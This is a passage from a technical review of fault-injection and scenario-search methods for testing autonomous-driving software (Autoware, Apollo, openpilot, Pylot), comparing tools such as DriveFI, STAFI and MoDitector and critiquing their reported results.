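| Orientation estimate | 5 completed | 5 completed |
| Satellite positioning | 5 completed | 5 completed |

A timeout means the car did not reach its destination within three minutes but did no harm. Autoware stopped the car when the lidar data became noisy, but when the lidar stopped sending data, Autoware kept driving until it hit a vehicle or a pedestrian. Missing sensor data should be easier to detect than noisy data, so an engineer could probably fix this with a rule that stops the car when lidar messages no longer arrive.

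The gyroscope showed the opposite pattern. Autoware locates itself mainly by matching lidar scans to a map, and a filter combines the result with data from the other sensors. If the gyroscope stops sending data, the filter runs without it and the lidar corrects the car's heading. If the gyroscope is noisy, the filter uses the wrong turning rates between lidar corrections, and the car swerves. The team repeated the noisy-gyroscope test 25 more times, and Autoware failed every time, with 14 collisions, 5 departures from the lane or route and 6 timeouts.

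These results depend heavily on the set-up. The camera did not work in the version of Autoware that the team used, so losing the lidar removed the car's only way of detecting obstacles. A car with working cameras might have stopped. The route also had plenty of buildings that the car could match against its map. On an open highway the car would rely more on satellite positioning, so a fault in that system could be much more serious.

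The noise was also simpler than many real sensor errors. It was random and centred on the true value, so its effects tend to cancel out over many readings, whereas the effects of a steady drift in one direction do not. Autoware's tolerance of a noisy accelerometer is therefore weak evidence that it would tolerate a drifting one.

### Message timing

Correct data can still arrive too late, for example because a processor is overloaded, a network is congested or a sensor is slow. To imitate this, the tester needs to be able to delay messages but does not need to understand their contents.

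AVFI pauses the driving network's output for a set number of frames, then either replays the old outputs or drops them. In the first experiments, a delay of 30 frames, or two seconds, greatly increased traffic violations per kilometre. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers 20 m in that time. *FaultGene* delays the timestamps on sensor data instead. If the delay is longer than the perception model can tolerate, the frame counts as lost.

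Injected delays are usually simpler than real ones. An overloaded processor slows several modules at once by varying amounts, while a hook on one topic delays only that topic. Simulation can also hide delays that would occur in a real car. Matos and colleagues ran CARLA in a mode in which the simulated clock advances only on command, so slow hardware does not change the timing of simulated events. This makes tests repeatable, but testers who want late data must inject the delay.

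### Module outputs

The openpilot injector changes the output of perception. An injected error can represent any cause of the same wrong output, such as a dirty lens, a flipped bit or a poorly trained network. The tester needs to know the format of the messages between modules and what each value means.

This method also lets a tester leave out the perception module and the simulated sensors. The simulator already has a list of every object's true position. A perception error model adds errors to that list and passes it to planning. Some models learn the errors, including how long they tend to last, from data collected on real vehicles. Nascimento and colleagues point out that some perception error models start from the objects that exist in the simulation, so they can remove or misplace a car but cannot add one that isn't there.

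Nascimento and colleagues built an injector that can also add objects. They call the resulting errors hallucinations, meaning false perceptions that the rest of the software treats as real. Their injector produces six types:

- **Missed detection:** a real vehicle disappears from the list.
- **Blind region:** every vehicle within a strip 40°, 50° or 60° wide disappears.
- **Phantom perception:** a vehicle that does not exist appears.
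- **Angular drift:** the positions of vehicles rotate by 5° to 25°, as if a camera had slipped on its mount.
- **Linear drift:** the distance of every crossing vehicle from the intersection changes by the same random proportion, up to 100%.
- **Latency:** the information arrives about 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late.

At the intersection without signals, five cars with right of way approached along a one-way street, accelerating to 54 km/h, and the ego vehicle's control software searched for a gap between them. Both the 8,695 baseline runs and the 9,661 runs with the injector switched on included ordinary sensor error.

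The odds of a collision are the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without one. The researchers also compared the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and any other car during the crossing, which averaged 8.62 m in the baseline runs.

| Hallucination | Odds of collision relative to baseline | Change in average minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | 5.20 times | −1.42 m |
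| Blind region | 4.92 times | −1.85 m |
| Angular drift | 2.52 times | −1.72 m |
| Phantom perception | 2.23 times | −1.60 m |
| Latency | 1.81 times | −1.11 m |
| Linear drift | 1.46 times (not statistically significant) | −1.52 m |
| All types together | 3.09 times | −1.60 m |

The baseline odds of a collision were about 0.01, so after a fivefold increase roughly one run in 20 ended in a collision. Losing a vehicle from the list was more dangerous than misplacing it. Individual faults varied widely around these averages. A 25° drift to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.23, while drifts to the left had no significant effect. Hiding or inventing the first car in the line multiplied the odds by about six, but doing the same with the third car cut them to about a quarter of the baseline. All the cars came from the left at fixed spacings, so the ranking could differ at another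 intersection.

Linear drift seems to reduce the safety margin without causing more collisions. Nascimento and colleagues take this as a sign of hidden risk that a collision count would miss. The evidence is weak for both the smaller margin and the absence of extra collisions. Linear drift accounted for only 10 of the 200 test conditions, or about 500 runs. With so few runs and such rare collisions, the data are consistent with anything from a one-third reduction in the odds of a collision to nearly a threefold increase.

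The distance results have a more serious problem. In half of the test conditions, the injector made one random draw at the start of each run to decide whether the hallucination would occur. The probability ranged from 1% to 50% and averaged about 18%, so about 82% of these runs contained no hallucination and should have matched the baseline. Even if the distance had dropped to zero in every affected run, the average for these conditions would have fallen by only about 1.57 m, less than the reported 1.73 m.

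The runs with the injector switched on must therefore have differed from the baseline in some other way. The injector may have changed the timing of the control software, which is the kind of problem that Matos and colleagues' check can detect. The collision results look sounder, because the odds of a collision did not differ significantly from the baseline when the probability of a hallucination was only 1% or 5%.

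### Processor registers

A register is a small store inside a processor that holds a value the processor is using. Cosmic radiation or a low supply voltage can flip a bit in it. To inject this fault, the tester needs a tool that can interrupt or modify the program at the level of single instructions. *FaultGene* uses LLFI for the CPU and NVBitFI for the GPU, and both flip bits at chosen places.

A hook between modules always delivers a well-formed message with a wrong value in it. A flipped bit in a register can instead crash the program, if the program uses the bad value as a memory address, or cause an error that spreads through thousands of later calculations and slightly alters many outputs. Register injection can reproduce these effects, but it cannot represent a failing power supply or a sensor that was wrong from the start. The results are also specific to the program and processor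 under test, so engineers may need to repeat the work after an update.

### Neural-network weights

A network keeps its weights in memory while the car drives and uses them for every camera frame. A flipped bit in a weight therefore affects every frame until the weight is reloaded, while one in a register usually affects a single calculation.

The damage depends on which bit flips. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the sign bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it to −0.5. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping the lowest bit of the fraction changes it by less than one ten-millionth.

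In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) injected bit flips into Supercombo, openpilot's driving network. The network estimates the lane's shape, the position and speed of the vehicle ahead, and the path the car should take. Its last layers calculate these quantities directly, so they do little to reduce errors from earlier layers.

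The researchers flipped two bits at a time because the usual error-correcting memory can repair one flipped bit but not two. It can still detect two, so the test assumes that the car keeps using the damaged weights, when a well-designed system might reload the network or alert the driver.

Supercombo has more than 53 billion possible pairs of bits to flip, so Zhao and colleagues used a search to choose which to flip. Their injector then waits for a dangerous moment before switching to the damaged network. For faults that cause unwanted acceleration, it waits until the car is closing in on the vehicle ahead and would cover the gap in less than a set time, such as 2.5 seconds. For steering faults, it waits until the car is close to a lane boundary and moving fast enough.

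This method requires the network's file and enough knowledge of its structure to alter it. It cannot represent mistakes the network learned in training, since those are already in the original weights. AVFI uses a simpler method that adds random noise to the weights. This needs no search, but it changes the network in a way that a single memory error would not.

### Actuator commands

The last injection point is the stream of throttle, brake and steering commands from the stack. These commands are easy to access because the simulator has to receive them. A wrong command can represent a fault in the control module or in the network that carries commands to the brakes and steering. AVFI, for instance, can intercept a command from the driving neural network and corrupt it before it reaches the simulator.

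The position of the hook also matters, because a real car with openpilot has a small device called Panda that blocks commands outside set limits, including acceleration above 2 m/s² and braking harder than 3.5 m/s². Panda may block a command that the tester corrupts before this check, but nothing will block one corrupted afterwards. Panda is not part of the simulation, so Chen, Xiao and colleagues wrote their own version of its checks. A tester who leaves the checks out may record accidents that the real device would prevent.

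Command faults bypass most of the software, so they mainly show how much room the car has and how quickly the next commands correct the error. They cannot represent a brake that responds weakly to a correct command, so testing that requires changing the simulated vehicle.

### End-to-end models

Some of these injection points disappear when one neural network does most of the driving. The network in the AVFI experiments took in a camera image and a few measurements, such as speed, and produced driving commands. It had no list of objects from which a tester could delete a pedestrian. Testers could change only the inputs, the weights, the processor's state, or the timing and values of the commands.

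A tester can still make the pedestrian disappear by editing the camera image. In a car with several sensors, the edit has to be consistent across all of them and from one frame to the next. Otherwise, the test will measure how the software reacts to the inconsistency rather than to the missing pedestrian. The tester could also change values inside the network, but those values rarely have a clear meaning such as "pedestrian, 20 m ahead."

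Nascimento and colleagues argue that their method also works for end-to-end networks, because the same distortions would affect the inputs that the network uses to choose an action. This is true of a network that receives a list of objects, but not of one that receives only camera images, because there is no perception output to change.

openpilot falls between the two designs. Supercombo does most of the work, but it passes readable quantities to separate planners, including the distance to the vehicle ahead. This is why Chen, Xiao and colleagues could inject a distance error at all. Their injector changes one or two of these outputs and leaves the rest as they were. A real patch changes the image, so it could also shift the network's estimates of the lane and the other car's speed. The injected fault may therefore be easier or harder to handle than the patch it imitates.

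## Why do most injected faults cause no accident, and how are the dangerous ones found?

Jha and colleagues injected random faults into NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0 in about 5,000 simulated runs, and none was hazardous. They counted a run as hazardous if the car came within 1 m of an obstacle ahead or moved more than 0.8 m from the centre of its lane. Most of the errors disappeared before they reached the steering or the pedals, and the rest came when the car had room to recover. To find the dangerous faults, a tester has to look for moments when an error would reach the steering or pedals and the car would not have room to recover.

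### How errors disappear

The simplest protection against a fault is new data. In the earlier example, a flipped bit changed the distance to a van from 50 m to 114 m. The next pass replaces the wrong figure before the car has travelled more than 33 cm, so the car still stops within its 10 m margin. But new data cannot repair a corrupted network weight, and software that combines information from several frames can prolong an error. Jha and colleagues saw DriveAV misclassify objects for up to eight frames in a row after a processor fault, about a second at the study's 7.5 frames per second.

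The stack may also get the same information from another source. Sensor fusion combines camera and lidar data, so one sensor can make up for a fault in the other. Tracking keeps an object in the stack's model of its surroundings when the detector misses it for a frame. DriveAV runs a separate neural network that looks for drivable space. If a fault deletes a stopped car from the list of obstacles, this network can still mark the road there as blocked.

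Smoothing lowers the peak of a brief error in the commands by spreading it over time. Suppose a filter sets each acceleration command to 80% of the previous output plus 20% of the new request. If one request is 5 m/s² too high, the output is 1 m/s² too high in that pass, 0.8 m/s² in the next and 0.64 m/s² in the one after. At 60 passes a second, the car still gains about 0.08 m/s of unwanted speed, the same as without the filter.

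The stack can correct that extra speed. In one DriveAV run, Jha and colleagues corrupted the throttle command for 30 consecutive frames, about four seconds. The car sped up, and DriveAV then braked harder than in the fault-free golden run until it had removed the extra speed. This correction works only if the car has enough time and distance left.

Whether a fault causes a hazard therefore depends on the road situation as well as the software. In one Apollo scenario, all the other vehicles stayed in a different lane from the self-driving car, and the researchers found no single fault that could cause a hazard.

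### Tracing errors through Autoware

In *BRAUM* (2022), Gan, Whatmough and colleagues traced where errors disappear inside Autoware. They made 14,196 injections across 23 of its processes over 30 days. Some injections flipped a bit in a processor register. Others imitated a software bug by adding a random value to a process's output, or imitated an attack by, for example, deleting a detected object. They also ran the same scenario 5,000 times without a fault to measure normal variation. They then worked backwards from the final commands to find the process where each error had stopped.

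| Process that received the fault | Share of errors that reached the commands |
|---|---|
| Lidar filtering, object detection, tracking, fusion and prediction | 0% |
| Matching lidar scans to the map | 23.4% |
| Following the planned path | 17.8% |
| Setting the speed for obstacles and stop lines | 36.3% |
| Smoothing the commands | 69.2% |
| Final output step | 80.6% |
| Deciding when to switch between driving and stopping | 100% |

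Sensor fusion stopped the perception errors. Autoware compares the objects found by the camera with those found by the lidar and discards any camera object without a match. It then combines the resulting object list with the raw lidar points, so a car missing from the list still shows up as occupied space.

Other errors had no effect because the software never read the wrong value. For example, while Autoware waits for permission to start driving, it ignores the signals that would tell a moving car to go or stop. The same error could matter once the car is moving.

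When an error occurs close to the output, few later processing steps remain that could reduce it. Autoware's smoothing filter reduced one error from 62% to 35%, but the largest errors always got through.

The zero for perception understates the risk, because when one sensor's data was wrong, the other's was still correct. Nascimento and colleagues corrupted the object list after fusion and found that deleting a vehicle multiplied the odds of a collision by five. The fusion rules also keep a lidar object that the camera has not seen, so a phantom car in the lidar data should survive both steps. The result may still have been zero because the phantoms were not in the car's path in this scenario, or because the researchers counted an output as corrupted only if it was far outside its normal range.

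The high figures near the output overstate the danger because a wrong command is not always unsafe. Gan and colleagues point out that the stack would probably correct a brief error within the next few frames.

*VAP* (Wan, Gan and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in a simulated drone, where faults in planning and control caused mission failures more than twice as often, on average, as faults in the earlier stages. The most vulnerable processes also tend to be quick to run. Three of Autoware's control processes take less than 0.1 ms each, compared with 42 ms for camera detection, so running them twice adds little computing time. Gan and colleagues added a check that reruns a process when it finds an abnormal value, which cut the share of errors that got through the final output step from 80.6% to 8.3%.

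*FaultGene* reports a similar ranking on real embedded hardware. Bit flips in the perception process reduced the mission completion rate least, and those in the control process reduced it most. The size of the effect depended on the manoeuvre. In its reference hardware tests, losing 1% of camera frames left at least 97% of missions successful in all three manoeuvres. When the car lost 10% of frames, it still completed 94% of missions that involved following another vehicle and 89% of those with a sharp curve, but only 55% of those that required overtaking.

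### Random injection in DriveFI

DriveFI is a fault-injection tool that Jha and colleagues built in 2019. In one set of tests, it flipped one or two bits in the result of a randomly chosen GPU instruction while DriveAV drove on a simulated freeway. Each of the 2,400 runs had one fault. The fault changed a steering, throttle or brake command in 1.9% of runs, and none of those changes made the car unsafe.

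Another 7.35% of the faults made the software crash or hang. The researchers assumed that a real vehicle would have backup systems to recover from this, and did not test the recovery. This is a large assumption, because crashes and hangs were almost four times as common as wrong commands. In the van example, the car could tolerate only half a second without perception output, so a backup that took a second to start would be too late.

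DriveFI can also overwrite the outputs of individual modules. Each of its 41 fault types sets one output to a particular wrong value. A fault might set the throttle to its maximum, make an obstacle or lane marking disappear, or double a measured speed. The researchers only doubled or halved such measurements because the stack might have detected a larger error.

Corrupting one output for a single, randomly chosen frame caused no hazard. Corrupting randomly chosen outputs with random values for 10 to 100 frames in a row also caused no hazard, but it increased Apollo's greatest distance from the lane centre from 0.34 m to 0.7 m, just under the 0.8 m limit.

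A few hazards appeared when the same output stayed wrong throughout. In one Apollo run, the throttle was at its maximum for 30 frames, as in the DriveAV run that ended safely, but this time the corruption began when the car did not have enough time to stop.

To compare modules, the researchers counted the runs in which the car came closer to an obstacle, or drifted further from the lane centre, than in any fault-free run. For Apollo, this happened in 46% of runs with a steering fault, 43% with a faulty lane type, 10% with a faulty obstacle class and 7% with a throttle fault. DriveAV was less affected than Apollo by missing lanes and obstacles, which the researchers attribute partly to its free-space network.

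### Predicting which faults are critical

A fault that lasts one frame is more likely in practice than one that lasts 30, so Jha and colleagues wanted to find the single-frame faults that cause a hazard. Each Apollo scenario had 2,400 frames, and with 41 fault types there were 98,400 possible faults per scenario, far too many to simulate. DriveFI therefore predicts the effect of each fault and simulates only the ones that look dangerous.

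The prediction uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a probability distribution that depends on its causes. The researchers copied the arrows from the stack's data flow. The car's measured motion and the model of its surroundings influence the raw commands, which influence the smoothed commands, which in turn influence the car's motion in the next frame. The network covers three consecutive frames and treats each variable as normally distributed around a weighted sum of its causes.

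The researchers estimated the weights from simulated drives, including some with random faults. Some variables hardly change in normal driving, so without the faults the network would have had no data on what happens when those variables change.

To represent a fault, DriveFI uses the do-operator, a tool from the mathematics of cause and effect. In normal driving, a high throttle usually means that the road ahead is clear. If a high throttle were entered as an ordinary observation, the network would infer a clear road and predict a safe outcome. The do-operator instead sets the throttle to the chosen value and removes the arrows leading into it. Any pedestrian ahead therefore stays in place, and only the consequences of the throttle change.

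The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the scenario without faults and record every variable in every frame.
2. For each frame and fault type, set the corrupted variable with the do-operator. Keep the recorded values for everything that the fault does not influence.
3. Calculate the most likely speed, heading and steering angle in the next frame.
4. Use the equations of motion to calculate the stopping distance from that state, then the safety potential.
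5. Simulate the faults that the calculation marks as critical, one at a time.

In symbols, the critical faults, which take the safety potential from above zero to zero or below, are:

$$F_{\text{crit}} = \{\, f : \delta > 0 \ \text{and}\ \hat{\delta}_{\text{do}(f)} \le 0 \,\}$$

The hat on the second δ means that it is a prediction.

The invented car from the van example needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s. A throttle fault adds 3 m/s² of acceleration for one frame, or 0.13 seconds. This raises the car's speed to 20.4 m/s and its stopping distance to 41.6 m, so the fault is critical only if the car has less than about 1.6 m to spare. It has much more than that in most frames of an ordinary drive, so a randomly timed fault of this kind is almost never critical.

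### Where Apollo was vulnerable

Jha and colleagues used this method on Apollo in three urban scenarios, but not on DriveAV. It marked 561 faults as critical. They simulated all of them, and 460 caused a hazard. Of those hazards, 95% were accidents involving a pedestrian. The 460 faults were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 frames.

| Corrupted variable | Share of the 561 critical faults |
|---|---|
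| Throttle command (collisions) | 24% |
| Input to the controller that smooths the commands | 18% |
| Class of an obstacle after sensor fusion | 15% |
| Lane type | 2% |
| Throttle command (lane violations) | 1.4% |
| Steering command | 1.4% |

More than half of the 41 fault types never appeared among the critical faults. A wrong obstacle class from the camera alone, before fusion, was one of the types that never appeared, while a wrong class after fusion was among the most dangerous faults. This fits the finding from Autoware that fusion compensates for errors in a single sensor.

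Apollo was vulnerable to faults in three situations. When a pedestrian first entered its model of its surroundings, a fault could remove the pedestrian or change their class. When the car began to brake, a fault could make it accelerate instead. Losing the lane markings was dangerous only on a bend with no vehicle ahead, because Apollo tends to follow the vehicle in front when the markings disappear.

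In the scenario with the most critical faults, the typical distance of closest approach was 11.19 m without a fault and 0.32 m with a critical one. At 50 km/h a car covers less than 2 m in one frame, so the car's movement during the faulty frame cannot explain the whole difference. The fault must have changed what Apollo did afterwards, perhaps by delaying braking.

The researchers compare such cases with a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. After the car ahead changed lanes, Autopilot accelerated and recognised the next vehicle too late. The cause was a design problem in perception rather than a temporary fault, but a temporary fault that delayed recognition at the same moment could have had the same result.

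Of the faults that the network marked as critical, 82% caused a hazard. The other 101 did not, probably because the network predicts only one frame ahead and the simulated car later corrected itself. The researchers could not simulate every fault that the network had ruled out, so nobody knows how many dangerous ones it missed.

The comparison with random injection is also uneven. About one in 640 of the possible faults in the three scenarios was hazardous (460 in total), so 5,000 random picks from the same list would have found about eight. The random experiments found none, but 2,400 of them injected processor faults into DriveAV, a different kind of fault in different software.

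The scenarios also affected the results, because none of them had a vehicle driving behind the ego vehicle. A fault that makes the car brake for no reason could cause a rear-end collision on a real road, but it could not in these tests.

### Choosing the moment with a hazard analysis

DriveFI needs a trained model of the stack, but a tester can also work out the risky moments in advance with Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering. The analyst lists the accidents to avoid, the commands that could lead to them, and then the conditions in which each command would be dangerous. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh, 2018) applies this method to openpilot.

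Their analysis of speed control uses headway time and whether the car is closing in on the vehicle ahead. Headway time is the distance to that vehicle divided by the car's own speed, and they treated about two to three seconds as safe.

| Headway time | Closing in? | Dangerous mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Yes | Accelerating, or failing to brake |
| Short | No | None |
| Long | Yes | Accelerating, or failing to brake |
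| Long | No | Braking, or failing to accelerate |

The injector uses each dangerous row as a trigger. To cause unwanted acceleration, for example, it waits until the headway time is short and the car is closing in on the vehicle ahead, then corrupts the sensor data for as long as both conditions hold.

The researchers ran 5,640 experiments with these triggers and another 5,640 in which the fault began at a random time and lasted until the end of the run. The faults affected radar, camera images, lane positions, and the speed and steering sensors. With the triggers, 35.8% of the faults that took effect led to a hazard, compared with 29.0% with random timing.

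Random timing nevertheless produced more hazards in total, 1,634 compared with 1,316. In about a third of the triggered runs, the risky conditions never arose, so no fault was injected. The two groups also had different mixes of faults. For instance, phantom vehicles on the radar, which rarely caused hazards, made up 11% of the randomly timed faults but only 4% of the triggered ones. With the same mix of faults as the random group, the triggered group would have had a hazard rate of about 31%, only slightly above the 29.0% for random timing.

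The value of the trigger also depended on the type of fault. Wrong lane positions led to a hazard in 99.8% of triggered cases and 78.3% of randomly timed ones. A vehicle disappearing from the radar led to a hazard in only 8.3% of triggered cases but 32.5% of randomly timed ones, probably because the fault lasted longer with random timing. Rubaiyat and colleagues say that the advantage of triggers needs testing in a larger experiment.

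The results also show that sensor fusion protects the car only if the software gives the second sensor enough weight to override the first. openpilot took the distance to the vehicle ahead from both radar and camera but relied mainly on the radar. Wrong camera distances never caused a hazard, but wrong radar data did, even when the camera data was correct.

### Searching for dangerous bits

In a neural network, the tester has to choose which of billions of possible faults to inject as well as when to inject it. One approach is to look for the weights that matter most to the network's output. Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues, in *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, gave each weight a score:

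$$I(w) = (g\,w)^2$$

Here $w$ is the weight and $g$ is the gradient, which measures how much a small change in the weight affects the network's error. The score estimates how much accuracy the network would lose without that weight.

In each run, two bits were flipped in one weight. Hazards occurred in 2.6% of openpilot runs when the weight was chosen at random and in 22.7% when it was one of the 50 highest-scoring weights. Accidents stayed below 1% in both cases, partly because openpilot hands control back to the driver when it detects a problem, which it did in about a fifth of the runs. The handover is safe only if the driver is paying attention.

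The researchers also tested Learning by Cheating, a research system that drives without human supervision. It has no such safety checks, and every hazard became an accident. Accidents occurred in 5.9% of the runs with faults in randomly chosen weights and 14% of those with faults in the top 50 weights.

Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems*, narrow the search for dangerous faults by layer. They first inject faults into the neural network on its own to find the sensitive layers, then test only those layers in closed-loop simulation. In their lane-keeping system, the sensitive parts included the early layers that process the image, while most of the middle layers tolerated faults well.

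STAFI, which Zhao and colleagues presented in April 2026, adds a search for specific dangerous behaviour, because a weight's high score does not show what the car will do if that weight is damaged. It takes the 100 highest-scoring weights in Supercombo, openpilot's driving network, and tries flipping individual bits while the network processes recorded drives. To cause unwanted acceleration, it keeps the flip that moves the planned path furthest forward, and to cause a swerve, it keeps the one that moves the path furthest sideways. It then repeats the search for a second bit.

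STAFI switches to the damaged network at risky moments identified through STPA. Zhao and colleagues tested it in 400 closed-loop runs, repeating each combination of four traffic scenarios and five fault types 20 times. The car started at 35 mph, 50 m behind another vehicle. The hazards were following the vehicle ahead too closely (a forward-collision hazard) and leaving the lane.

| Flipped bits | Timing | Forward-collision hazard | Lane-departure hazard | Hit the vehicle ahead | Side collision |
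|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random weights | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random weights | Risky moment | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Top 20 weights | Random | 3% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| STAFI's search | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| STAFI's search | Risky moment | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

The choice of bits mattered far more than the timing. Better timing raised the hazard rates by 8 to 11 percentage points but barely changed the number of collisions. These results may understate the value of timing, because the "random" times all fell between 20 and 40 seconds into the run, when the car was moving fast and the gap was shrinking.

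Zhao and colleagues say that STAFI finds 29.56 times as many critical faults as the best alternative. This figure matches the sum of the two hazard percentages in the last row (118.25) divided by the same sum for the top 20 weights (4). But the alternatives flipped only sign bits, while STAFI could also flip exponent bits, which do far more damage. This may be why choosing the top 50 weights produced almost no hazards in this test but produced hazards in 22.7% of runs in the test by Schmedding and colleagues.

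STAFI also worked on openpilot 0.10.3, a newer version with a redesigned network. In two of the scenarios, faults chosen to cause acceleration produced forward-collision hazards in 35% of runs and lane-departure hazards in 50%, while runs without a fault had no hazards.

The percentages for STAFI come from a search for the worst case, in which the tester picks the most damaging bits out of billions and flips them at a bad moment, so they are not accident rates. To estimate how often such a fault would cause a crash on the road, an engineer would need to know how often memory errors get past the car's protections, how many of them hit bits this harmful, and how often the car is in a risky situation when they do. The rows for random weights are closer to what an arbitrary memory error would do, and hazards in those rows were almost as rare as in the runs with no fault.

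## What does each method find that the other misses?

A scenario search tests a stack whose only faults are its own defects. An injection test usually starts from a scenario the stack has already driven safely. Failures in simulation fall into three classes, and neither method alone can find all three.

In a situation failure, the intact software mishandles something it meets on the road. In *Interventional Root Cause Analysis of Failures in Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception Systems*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues describe one in Autoware. A car came to an uphill ramp, treated the slope as an obstacle and got stuck in front of it. This happened because the planning module was reading the unfiltered lidar points, which included the slope, as well as perception's finished output. Object recognition was not at fault.

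In a tolerance failure, the software handles an ordinary situation well until something breaks. For example, Autoware always completed Matos and colleagues' test route without faults, but crashed every time they cut off the lidar's output.

In a combined failure, harm occurs only when a fault coincides with a demanding situation. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *ADDT*, dropped 10% of a simulated car's camera frames. The car still completed nearly all of its missions when following another vehicle, but only about half when overtaking.

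A scenario search would never find the lidar problem, because the lidar keeps working in every scenario the search tries. An injection test would probably miss the ramp failure, because the extra connection does no harm on a flat road, and on the ramp the golden run fails too, so the tester has no safe run to compare with.

The two methods can give opposite impressions of the same design choice. In the tests by Gan and colleagues, raw lidar points protected Autoware when objects were missing from its list, but they caused the failure on the ramp.

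### A study that used both methods

*MoDitector* comes closest to a direct comparison. Before building their own tool, its developers tried both methods on Pylot, an open-source modular driving stack, in the CARLA simulator.

They began with AV-FUZZER and a second scenario-search tool, BehAVExplor, which looks for scenarios that make the ego vehicle behave in varied ways. Both started from the same four situations: merging onto a highway, leaving it by an exit ramp, and turning left or right at an intersection without signals. Each tool ran for six hours. This was probably six hours per situation, since a simulation took about 215 seconds and BehAVExplor found 265 failures, too many for one six-hour run.

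For every failure, the researchers checked which modules had made an error just before the collision.

| Module responsible | AV-FUZZER | BehAVExplor |
|---|---|---|
| Perception alone | 9 | 6 |
| Prediction alone | 17 | 57 |
| Planning alone | 23 | 9 |
| Control alone | 2 | 3 |
| No single module | 47 | 190 |
| Total | 98 | 265 |

A single module caused 51 of the 98 failures that AV-FUZZER found and 75 of the 265 that BehAVExplor found. In most of the others, several modules had made errors before the collision.

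The researchers then injected random noise. They took 100 scenarios from the same searches that had gone well and disturbed the output of one module at a time. For perception, they enlarged, shrank or shifted the box around each detected object. For prediction and planning, they moved the points of the trajectory. They repeated each experiment three times and report these average failure rates:

| Disturbed module | Small noise | Medium noise | Large noise |
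|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (up to 10%, 20% or 50%) | 3% | 6% | 19% |
| Prediction (up to 0.1, 0.5 or 1 m) | 1% | 17% | 45% |
| Planning (up to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 m) | 3% | 15% | 31% |

The 6% for perception looks like a mistake, because the three repeats gave 3%, 1% and 9%, which average about 4%. The repeats also differed a lot. Large perception noise caused failures in 29% of scenarios in one repeat and 9% in another.

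The MoDitector paper concludes that neither approach is good at exposing the weaknesses of particular modules. Scenario search finds many failures but leaves their cause unclear, and most of them may come from the weakest module. Injecting noise into one module makes the source of the error clear but rarely causes a crash unless the noise is large.

The evidence for an uneven split between modules is weak. In a later experiment on the same four situations, BehAVExplor found an average of 34.3 failures due to planning and 19.3 due to prediction, compared with 9 and 57 in the table above.

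The rule for counting errors may also partly explain the large "no single module" group. The researchers counted a prediction as wrong if it was off by more than 0.1 m, giving less weight to distant objects. In their noise test, errors of up to 0.1 m led to a failure only 1% of the time. A collision that perception caused could therefore end up in the "no single module" row because prediction was harmlessly off by 12 cm.

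We can conclude little from the noise test about what fault injection can do at its best. The noise was random, and nobody searched for the most dangerous moment or error. It also never removed an object from the list, although deleting a vehicle was the most dangerous error that Nascimento and colleagues tried. On the other hand, the 100 scenarios came from tools that search for dangerous situations, so they may have left less margin for error than ordinary traffic, which would raise the failure rates.

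The noise table can't be used to rank the modules either, because a 50% change in the size of a box and a one-metre shift in a trajectory are not equivalent errors. The researchers also didn't check whether the noise exposed the same weaknesses as the searches. They used the searches to find situations that Pylot handles badly without added noise, and the noise to measure how wrong one module can be before the car crashes.

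### Searching for the failures of one module

MoDitector is a scenario-search tool that looks for failures caused by a module of the tester's choice. To do this it has to judge each module separately, although each one depends on the output of the modules before it. It measures four kinds of error:

- For perception, it compares the detected boxes with the simulator's true ones.
- For prediction, it compares the predicted paths with the paths that the other vehicles really took, after shifting the real paths by perception's position error. This avoids blaming prediction for a mistake it inherited.
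- For planning, it checks whether the planned path runs into any object at the place where perception and prediction put it.
- For control, it compares the car's actual position and speed with the planned ones.

The search then favours scenarios with a high score:

$$\phi = \sum_{t}\left(\delta^{M}_{t} - \bar{\delta}_{t}\right) - d_{\min}$$

Here $\delta^{M}_{t}$ is the chosen module's error at time $t$, $\bar{\delta}_{t}$ is the average error of the other modules, and $d_{\min}$ is the closest distance to another object. The sum covers the last half second of the run. A scenario scores high if the chosen module's error is large, the other modules' errors are small and the car comes close to a collision. MoDitector makes small changes to the speeds and weather in high-scoring scenarios and usually gives low-scoring ones new routes and speeds.

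The researchers compared it with random scenarios and the two earlier tools. Each run lasted three hours, and they averaged three repeats.

| Failures with one responsible module | Perception | Prediction | Planning | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios | 7.7 | 23.3 | 34.0 | 4.6 |
| AV-FUZZER | 13.0 | 25.3 | 29.3 | 6.7 |
| BehAVExplor | 18.3 | 19.3 | 34.3 | 7.0 |
| MoDitector | 55.3 | 75.3 | 71.7 | 14.3 |

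MoDitector found 216.7 such failures in total, and the best of the other tools, BehAVExplor, found 79.0. BehAVExplor's results for the separate situations add up to about 85, so the published total may be slightly too low. Random scenarios produced about 70, almost as many as the two tools that search for dangerous scenarios. Searching for near misses therefore seems to do little to isolate the faults of one module.

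The comparison may favour MoDitector. It found 83.7 failures in the highway-merging situation, but a three-hour run allows only about 61 simulations at 176 seconds each. The total must therefore combine separate runs for each of the four modules. If the other tools had one run per situation, MoDitector used four times as much simulator time.

MoDitector can also attribute a collision to the wrong module, because its rule looks only at the last half second before impact. In the earlier van example, a perception fault hid the van for 0.6 seconds, and the car then braked for about three seconds before hitting it. By the last half second, perception was correct again and the planned path ran into the van, so MoDitector would attribute the collision to planning.

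The perception formula averages only over detected objects, so missing an object completely does not raise the error. It also gives distant objects a lower weight without correcting the total, so even perfectly detected objects can count as a perception error if most of them are distant.

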